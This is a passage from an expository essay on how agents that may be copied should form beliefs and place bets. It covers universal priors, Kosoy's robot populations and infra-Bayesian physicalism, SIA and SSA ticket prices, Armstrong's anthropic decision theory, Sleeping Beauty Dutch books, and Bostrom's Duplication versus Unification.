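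In the one-or-ten case, by contrast, the copies never affect the percepts. The one-copy and ten-copy worlds give each copy the same distribution of actions and percepts, so they are the same universe by Meulemans and colleagues' definition. The prior weight of a universe is the combined weight of all the programs that produce it. In the earlier example, the agent would add the weights of the 500-bit and 505-bit programs and would no longer distinguish between them. San Martín and González recommended that statisticians merge equivalent hypotheses in this way.

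Their convergence theorem, an application of Blackwell and Dubins's result on merging, guarantees that the agent's predictions of its own actions and percepts approach the truth. The main condition is that its prior gives some weight to the true universe. An agent can meet this condition, and make accurate predictions, without any hypothesis about the number of copies.

Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a universal prior always links an agent's beliefs about its own policy with its beliefs about its surroundings, because a program can reuse code. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe one complicated agent, describing a world with two copies of it might take only a few bits more, while describing a world with two unrelated agents of the same complexity would take about another 1,000. If the agent meets something that behaves intelligently, the prior therefore favours explanations in which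 the two are alike. This doesn't give the agent a reason to believe in copies it never meets, since leaving them out will often make the program even shorter.

A prior that links an agent's actions to its surroundings can also mislead it about its copies. Suppose the program doesn't yet know whether it is the kind that pays into the shared fund. Its prior gives ten copies a probability of 80% if it is and 20% if it isn't, which averages to 50%. When it decides to pay, it treats that action as evidence, so its credence in ten copies rises to 80%, and nothing it observes afterwards will lower it. The change is reasonable if the operator makes more copies of generous programs. In the one-or-ten case she tosses a coin and runs the same program either way, so a prior with this link would be a mistake. Meulemans and colleagues describe a similar trap, in which an agent takes any departure from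 its usual policy as a sign that it lives in a world with low rewards.

### Populations of copied robots

All these hypotheses assign probabilities to a single history. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, has argued that such ordinary hypotheses can fail if the environment keeps copying the agent. She considers a population of robots that remember everything they have seen, and examines the memories of one chosen at random. As with the red and blue rooms, copying affects how often each observation appears in those memories.

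Her simplest example has two states, A and B. At each step, a robot in state A moves to state B, while a robot in state B becomes two robots, one in each state. The population starts with one robot in A. After one step there is still one robot, which remembers AB. After two steps, one robot remembers ABA and another remembers ABB. After three steps there are three robots, with the memories ABAB, ABBA and ABBB.

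| Steps so far | Robots | Share whose memories begin ABA | Share whose memories begin ABB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 5 | 8 | 3/8 | 5/8 |

In an ordinary environment, the probability of an observation depends only on what the agent has seen and done up to that point, not on when somebody later asks about it. The beginning ABA would need a probability of 1/2 to match the robots sampled after two steps and 1/3 to match those sampled after three, so no single environment can match both. This is true even though the physical process involves no chance and a robot that knew the rules could calculate every figure in the table.

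The shares in this example converge to about 38% and 62%, and their ratio tends to the golden ratio. Kosoy points out that something similar happens whenever there is only one possible action and a finite number of states, each of which can eventually lead to every other. The apparent probability of an outcome is proportional to the number of robots it produces multiplied by their relative number of descendants in the long run. An ordinary hypothesis with these probabilities can describe what late robots remember.

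This solution fails when the robots can choose what to do. In Kosoy's second example they have three actions:

- *Shuffle* puts a robot in state A or state B with equal probability and makes no copies.
- *Double A* turns a robot in state A into two robots in state A and has no effect on a robot in state B.
- *Double B* does the same for state B.

Suppose 1,000 robots shuffle, leaving about 500 in each state, and then all choose *double A*. There are now about 1,000 robots in state A and 500 in state B, so two-thirds of the robots remember that the shuffle led to A. If they had all chosen *double B*, only a third would remember this. The same happens in every round if they alternate between shuffling and doubling.

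The apparent probability that a shuffle leads to A is therefore 2/3 or 1/3, depending on an action that comes after the shuffle. This cannot happen in an ordinary environment, where later actions cannot change the probability of an earlier observation. Kosoy compares it to Newcomb's problem, in which someone predicts your choice and arranges the situation accordingly before you choose.

A robot that has just shuffled can see which state it is in, but these probabilities are still useful for comparing theories with memories. A robot from a population that always doubles A will probably remember more As than Bs after its shuffles, and an ordinary learner will conclude that shuffling favours A. The probabilities are also useful for choosing a policy in advance. Suppose a robot earns a point whenever a shuffle leaves it in state A, and the aim is to maximise the score of a random late robot.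 Always doubling A gives about 2/3 of a point per shuffle, and always doubling B gives 1/3. An ordinary learner would see no difference between the two policies, because neither action affects the result of any past or future shuffle.

### A hypothesis for the average robot

Kosoy's proposed remedy uses *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can leave some questions open and the agent chooses the policy that does best in the worst case. (Her infra-Bayesian physicalism extends this to hypotheses about which programs the universe is running.) An imaginary adversary, Murphy, answers the open questions in whatever way gives the agent the least reward. The hypothesis about the robots works as follows:

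1. Murphy picks a moment and guesses the policy that the robots follow until then.
2. A simulation runs the whole population up to that moment, using the guessed policy, and picks one robot at random.
3. The agent receives that robot's observations one at a time.
4. If the agent ever acts differently from the simulated robot, it goes to "Nirvana", where it gets the maximum reward from then on. It also goes there once the chosen moment has passed.

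The fourth rule discourages Murphy from guessing the wrong policy, because a wrong guess would eventually reward the agent. If the guess is correct, the agent sees what a random robot remembers at a moment Murphy chooses. Murphy can choose any moment, so the hypothesis is compatible with both the 1/2 in the first row of the table and the 1/3 in the second. The hypothesis also accounts for the effect of later actions, because the simulation carries them out before the agent sees its first observation.

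The two examples need only arithmetic, and the second shows that no ordinary environment gives the right probabilities for both policies. The case for the remedy is less complete. Kosoy argues that the average robot will learn the hypothesis, but she assumes that it belongs to a learnable class. If it does, and if the robots care about the distant future and the sample comes from even later, their average reward should be close to or above the best that the hypothesis guarantees. She conjectures, but has not verified, that no policy could achieve a higher average than that guarantee. She considers it known that infra-Bayesian agents can learn environments in which observations depend on later actions, but only very probable that ordinary Bayesian agents cannot.

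Kosoy expects the same conclusions to hold if some robots count for more than others, as long as the weighting stays fixed. She infers that a theory of learning does not have to specify one correct way to count minds, because an agent can be rational under every way of counting at once. But if so, an agent's success at learning can't be used to determine which way of counting is right.

It also would not reveal the size of the population, because making twice as many robots at every step in the same proportions would leave the shares in the table unchanged, as with the red and blue rooms. Kosoy's robots lose nothing by not knowing the size, because their goal is an average. If their goal were a total, as with the shared fund, a population that had learned everything its members could remember might still make the wrong payment in every round.

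## Acting on an unknown count, and theories that leave the count out

An agent that cannot learn how many copies of it exist may still face choices that depend on the number. Suppose the operator in the one-or-ten case offers every copy the same ticket for *x*. The ticket pays 1 if there are ten copies and nothing if there is one. She hides the winnings from the copies, because a copy that saw its winnings would know how the coin had landed. The copies run in lockstep, so either all of them buy or none do.

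### Prices for one ticket

Each copy of an agent is offered a ticket that costs *x* and pays 1 if there are ten copies, but nothing if there is only one. A lone copy that buys the ticket loses *x*, while each of ten copies that buys it gains 1 − *x*. How much a copy should pay depends on its credence that there are ten copies and on how it combines the copies' gains.

A program that keeps its credence at 1/2 and wants the copies' total gain to be as large as possible calculates:

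1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × 10 × (1 − *x*) = 5 − 5.5*x*

This is positive as long as *x* is below 10/11, or about 0.91. If the program cares about the average gain per copy instead, the factor of 10 disappears:

1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − *x*

It then pays at most 1/2. A program that uses SIA has a credence of 10/11 in ten copies. If it also counts the total, it calculates:

1/11 × (−*x*) + 10/11 × 10 × (1 − *x*) = (100 − 101*x*) ÷ 11

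It pays up to 100/101, or about 0.99. In each case, the ratio of the highest acceptable price to 1 minus that price equals the prior odds in favour of ten copies, multiplied by 10 if the program uses SIA and by another 10 if it counts the total.

| Credence and goal | Fair coin | One-in-five chance of ten copies | Odds of 32 to 1 against ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, average gain | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
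| Prior, total gain | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| SIA, average gain | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| SIA, total gain | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Watching the lamp would not change any number in the table. The prices in the first column are based on the operator's coin, and those in the last column on the universal learner's odds, which depend on the choice of programming language.

The bottom row is hard to defend even by the program's own standard. Suppose the operator repeats the experiment 200 times at a price of 0.95, and the coin lands heads 100 times. The lone copies lose 95 and the 1,000 copies in groups of ten gain 50, so the total falls by 45. This happens because the program counts the copies twice, once in its credence and once in its goal. A supporter of SIA can avoid the double counting by having each copy consider only its own ticket, which brings the price back to 10/11.

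### Why bets do not reveal a credence

The two middle rows of the table agree in every column, and they would agree for any other bet. SIA multiplies a world's weight by the number of copies in it, and averaging divides the copies' total gain by the same number, so these factors cancel. For example, if the copies jointly buy a single ticket that pays 1 into a shared fund, both programs pay up to 1/2 for it. Someone who sees only what the copies buy can therefore learn the combined effect of credence and goal, but not how much comes from each.

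Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) avoids the question of which credence is right. An agent uses the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, such as the coin's, and treats all the decisions linked to its own as a single decision. It then chooses whatever best serves its goals. Suppose Sleeping Beauty can buy a ticket at each waking that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She would pay up to £2/3 per ticket if she totals her copies' gains and up to £1/2 if she averages them. These are the most that a thirder and a halfer, respectively, would pay for a single ticket.

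Beauty can total her copies' gains without caring about anyone else. Armstrong describes a Beauty who wants a chocolate bar for herself and not for Cinderella, but doesn't mind which of her copies gets it. She makes the same bets as a Beauty who cares about everybody.

Armstrong derives these prices by asking what Beauty would plan before she goes to sleep and requiring her later selves to keep to the plan. Planning ahead also distinguishes the two middle rows. Suppose the program was already running as a single copy before the operator tossed the coin, and could set the price its later copies would pay. A program that keeps its prior and counts the total would choose 10/11, and its copies would agree. A program that uses SIA and averages would choose 1/2, since it has nothing to reweight while there is only one copy. Once copied, it would want to pay up to 10/11 and would regret the commitment.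 In the one-or-ten case no copy was running before the toss, so this test can't be used. Armstrong treats agents created only after the toss the same way as Beauty, on the grounds that their decision has the same structure.

So under his theory the decision no longer depends on the dispute between SIA and SSA, but it still depends on the number of copies. The first two columns of the table differ because the probability of ten copies is different. A program with a bad prior will keep paying a bad price, which produces the same permanent regret as the shared fund did.

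### Betting a share of one purse

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, accepted one at a time, that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock constructed one in 2004 against a Beauty who gives heads a probability of 1/2 at every waking. Before she sleeps, she accepts a bet that wins slightly more than 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At each waking, she accepts a bet that wins slightly more than 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and wins about 10. If it lands tails, she wins about 15 and loses 10 at each of her two wakings. Either way, she loses about 5 overall.

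Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects that a sensible bettor would not accept such bets just because their expected value is positive. He gives the example of a coin toss that adds 50% to your stake on heads and subtracts 40% on tails. The expected gain is 5%, but one win and one loss leave you with 90% of what you started with, so anyone who keeps staking everything will almost certainly be ruined.

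In his version of the experiment, Beauty has a single purse. At each waking she can stake a fraction *b* of it on tails at even odds, without knowing how much it contains. One experiment with heads and one with tails multiply her wealth by:

(1 − *b*) × (1 + *b*)²

Her wealth grows fastest in the long run when *b* is 1/3, at about 9% per experiment. Staking everything would give a higher expected value, but the first loss would leave her with nothing.

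Abramowitz points out that Beauty can reach 1/3 in two ways. Before the experiment, she can give heads a probability of 1/2 and take into account that she will bet twice if the coin lands tails. At a waking, she can give heads a probability of 1/3 and consider one bet. Both calculations maximise the same quantity, so the size of her bet doesn't show which credence she has.

He also proves that Beauty is safe from Dutch books if she uses 1/3 at each waking and accepts only bets that would make her wealth grow, but not if she uses 1/2. In his example, a bet before sleep doubles her wealth on tails and loses her slightly more than a third of it on heads. A bet at each waking increases her wealth by half on heads and loses her slightly less than a third of it on tails. A Beauty who uses 1/2 accepts both, and ends with slightly less than she started with on heads and about eight-ninths of it on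 tails.

The second result depends on the halfer evaluating the waking bet as if it happened once, although she knows that it happens twice on tails. If she kept her credence of 1/2 but allowed for both bets, she would see that one heads run and one tails run together multiply her wealth by about 3/2 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 2/3, and she would refuse. The Dutch book is a good reason not to combine a credence of 1/2 with betting one waking at a time, but it doesn't show that the credence is wrong.

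The result also does not apply directly to the ten machines. Beauty wakes at successive times and bets from a single bankroll, so each bet builds on the last. Ten simultaneous copies with separate bankrolls would not increase one another's stakes, and someone would have to decide how to weigh the ten bankrolls before asking which bet was best.

### One experience or ten

All the prices so far assume that ten identical copies can have ten gains, which seems obvious when the gains are money in ten accounts. Suppose instead that the program can spend 4 credits from the shared fund to play a minute of music in every running room, and that one minute of enjoyment is worth 1 credit. If ten copies have ten separate experiences, the music is worth 1 or 10 credits, depending on the coin. At even odds the average is 5.5, so the program should pay. If all the copies share one experience, the music is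 worth 1 credit however many machines are running, so the program should refuse and doesn't need to know the number.

Bostrom calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. He thinks the question is more than verbal because it matters morally. Duplication implies that copying a brain in severe pain creates more pain, and Unification implies that it doesn't. He finds it implausible that torturing a person could be less wrong because a brain in exactly the same state exists elsewhere.

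His argument is stronger if the universe is infinite and every possible human brain state occurs somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause a new experience, whether of pain or pleasure. A brain might start producing experience at 10:32 pm, when it happened to enter a state found nowhere else, and stop two minutes later. In a 2008 mailing-list reply, a writer signing as Bruno calls the appeal to ethics "wishful thinking", because a view can be true even if it makes ethics difficult. He suggests that ethics survives because some histories are relatively rare and others common. But this seems to reintroduce the counting that Unification was supposed to remove.

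Bostrom also argues from evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 K. In an infinite universe, some observers will get 3.1 K by mistake, but far more will get the right figure, which is why a measurement is informative. If identical experiences count only once, as Unification holds, this difference disappears. There are about as many possible experiences of reading 3.1 K as of reading 2.7 K, and each would occur once. A supporter of Unification therefore needs another explanation of why we can trust measurements.

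Zuboff defends Unification by imagining that surgeons exchange your body with that of a duplicate across the room, one small piece at a time. No single exchange seems to move you to the other side, yet at the end all your original matter is there. He concludes that you were in both places from the start. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, whether we describe the two brains as having swapped places or swapped their matter.

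### Dividing a computer

Bostrom's own example makes the number of experiences harder to state. He imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious program, and divides it in two:

1. Current flows along each wire as usual.
2. Someone imagines a flat surface running down the middle of the wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. Someone inserts a thin insulating sheet along that surface.
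4. Someone cuts through the sheet and moves the two halves far apart.

There is one computer at the first step and two at the fourth. Imagining a surface changes nothing, and moving two halves that already work independently shouldn't create a mind, so Bostrom places the change at the third step. Before that step, a blockage in the upper half of a wire would make current flow around it through the lower half. Afterwards, each half would operate independently and could respond to different inputs. The third step leaves the actual currents the same and changes only how the halves would behave if there were a blockage or their inputs differed.

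Engineers could also add the insulation gradually. If they insulate one component at a time, the first separated logic gate is far too simple to have an experience, and part of a second experience appears only when a large enough section of the circuit has run separately for long enough. Alternatively, they could insulate every component at once with a sheet that lets each signal through with some probability. There is one computer if that probability is 1 and two if it is 0. Bostrom argues that in some cases of this kind the number of identical experiences is a fraction.

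A program that accounted for this would need more than two hypotheses. "One copy or ten" is a complete list when the operator has ten separate machines, but it wouldn't be if those machines shared some of their circuits.

### Simulations that differ slightly

Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, argue for counting duplicates separately by considering what happens when they stop being identical. Suppose 100 identical simulations count as one observer, and then a fault shifts one simulated atom in one of them. It would be odd if that created a new observer, but requiring any particular larger difference seems arbitrary.

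Their horse race example makes the problem worse. In it, 1,000 simulated people are split into ten groups of 100 identical members, and each group has bet on a different one of the ten horses. If identical simulations count once, there are ten observers, and each should think she has a 1/10 chance of winning. After the race, the operators alter each of the 100 simulations that backed the winner in a slightly different way, too small for any of them to notice. There are now 100 winning observers and nine losing ones, so each should be 92% confident that she has won.

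If simulations that will differ later are counted separately from the start, each person should be 92% confident as soon as she has placed her bet, before the race begins. Schneider and Olum conclude that duplicates should always count separately, which keeps the chance at 1/10 throughout.

Schneider and Olum also describe difficulties with separate counting. Some computers perform every calculation twice for reliability, so a simulation running on one would be two observers because of an engineer's design choice. A second computer might only copy each state of the first into its own memory, without calculating anything. If 99 such machines are attached to one of two simulations, should you be 99% confident that you are that one? They find no clear reason to exclude the copying machine, or a magnetic tape that stores the states, or even the mathematical function that generates them. Their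 argument against counting identical simulations once is strong, but it leaves no satisfactory rule in its place.

### A theory in which duplicates add nothing

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel (2021) developed for embedded learners, accepts that there is no satisfactory way to count copies. Each hypothesis describes both the physical universe, seen from outside, and the possible outputs of computer programs. The agent looks for its own program in that universe.

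To find out whether a universe is running a program, the agent considers different outputs the program might have. If the physical world would look different depending on the output, the universe is running the program. Otherwise, the agent has no reason to think it is. Suppose a light is red with probability 80% if the program outputs 1 and 30% if it outputs 0. These probabilities differ by 50 percentage points, so the agent can be only 50% sure that the program is running.

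The agent applies the same test to itself. To see whether a hypothesis predicts that it will enter a red room, it asks whether the universe would look different if its program responded to a red room by raising the left hand instead of the right.

In the one-or-ten case, the universe would look different if the program chose differently, whether one machine or ten were running it. The test therefore gives the same answer in both cases and cannot show how many machines are running it. The agent's *loss function*, which measures how bad an outcome is, depends only on which computations run and what they output, so an exact duplicate does not change the loss. If the agent values a minute of its program hearing music at 1 credit, it will refuse to pay 4, just as it would under Unification.

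Kosoy explains the reason to Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. A program running on two servers seems to exist in two copies, whether the servers are in separate rooms or side by side. The count is less clear for a single server that computes every byte twice to guard against errors, or one with thicker wires. She says there is no such thing as the number of copies that have seen the same history. Copies that see different things are still distinct, and a hypothesis can imply that the agent sees both a red room and a green one.

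An agent of this kind can still have beliefs about hardware. It could believe with probability 1/2 that ten machines are running, and this would matter if it cared about the electricity bill. But it doesn't need to know how many machines are running to know how well its own copies are doing.

The original theory also has a stranger consequence, the *monotonicity principle*, which is that running more computations can never make things worse. However detailed a description of the universe is, finer details might contain further computations, so the agent can never be sure that a program isn't running. The agent also plans for the worst case, so if it wanted a program not to run, it would always assume the program was running, whatever it did.

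Under this principle, a selfish agent must regard death as the worst outcome and can never object to the creation of more copies, whatever happens to them. Kosoy and Appel call this odd, since people can easily imagine worlds worse than nothing. A 2025 version of the theory drops this principle, so an agent can prefer that a computation not run. But as long as the agent's loss depends on which computations run, and not on how often, it can object to the first brain in severe pain and still not object to an exact copy.

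### Copies that differ by one bit

Suppose the operator adds small dots to the lamp, and each machine turns each of its dots on or off at random. The dots don't affect how much a copy enjoys the music, but they give the copies different observation streams, so a program that counts each different experience once must count some of the copies separately.

Ten copies have on average about two different streams between them with one dot, 5.9 with three and 7.6 with four. Under FNC, these averages were the odds in favour of ten copies, but here they are the value of the music in credits if there are ten copies. The music is worth 1 credit if there is one copy, so at even odds its expected value is about 3.4 credits with three dots and 4.3 with four. If it costs 4 credits, the program should refuse it with three dots and buy it with four. A program that counts machines would value the music at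 5.5 credits for any number of dots.

It is hard to believe a fourth dot could matter this much. Unification has this problem, and so does infra-Bayesian physicalism if the loss function adds up the agent's different histories. Infra-Bayesian physicalism does better with the horse race, because a change that never reaches the agent's inputs does not alter its program or history, and so creates no new copy.

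Kosoy and Appel's loss function for a selfish agent avoids the jump in another way. If the agent has several different histories, only the best-off copy counts, so the music is worth 1 credit with any number of dots. But such an agent would also be indifferent if nine of its ten distinguishable copies lost everything, provided the tenth was doing well. Kosoy and Appel describe the definition as somewhat arbitrary. None of the three ways of counting gives an obviously acceptable answer for both identical copies and nearly identical ones.

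### Whether the problem has only moved

A critic could say that these theories don't solve the problem, because they replace one input that experience can't supply with another. The agent no longer needs a probability for the number of copies, or a rule like SIA, but it now needs to know whether to total or average its copies' gains and whether a second identical experience has any value.

Sometimes it is even unclear which kind of question is at issue. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, an online discussion, compares a certainty that some copy of you will survive with a 1% chance that any will. Most people would probably prefer the first, even if their own chance of survival were the same in both cases. One commenter asks whether they prefer it because they partly believe Unification or because they hold the moral view that two identical experiences are not worth twice as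 much as one. Either would lead to the same choice, just as SIA with averaging leads to the same price as the prior with totalling.

The reply is that this part of the problem belongs in the agent's values. If the operator has started ten machines, a program that believes there is only one is mistaken, but a program that knows there are ten and cares about its copies' average gain isn't mistaken about anything, and it has no regret by the standard of its own goals. People already disagree about whether a larger happy population is better than a smaller one, and nobody expects any number of observations to settle it.

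This is a good reply for Armstrong's theory. The choice between totalling and averaging looks like a real difference in goals, and making it explicit explains why people with the same information about Sleeping Beauty accept different bets. Similarly, the agent in the earlier game seemed to learn a counting rule, but its apparent learning came from the values it started with. But the reply covers only the rule, and the probability that the operator started ten machines is still a belief about the world that affects the price of the ticket.

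Infra-Bayesian physicalism goes further, because it makes the number of copies irrelevant to many goals. Avoiding the need to count is a poor reason to adopt a value. If a second copy's pain matters, it matters even to an agent that will never find out whether that copy exists. The theory fits the view that identical experiences count once, but anyone who agrees with Bostrom that a copied brain has a second experience would have to stop caring about that experience. The difficulty of counting copies in cases like thick wires and redundant servers doesn't seem like a strong enough reason to do so, since two machines in separate rooms are a clear case even if others are not. An agent that cares about both machines still needs a probability that the second is running, and has to get it from a record, a message or its prior.
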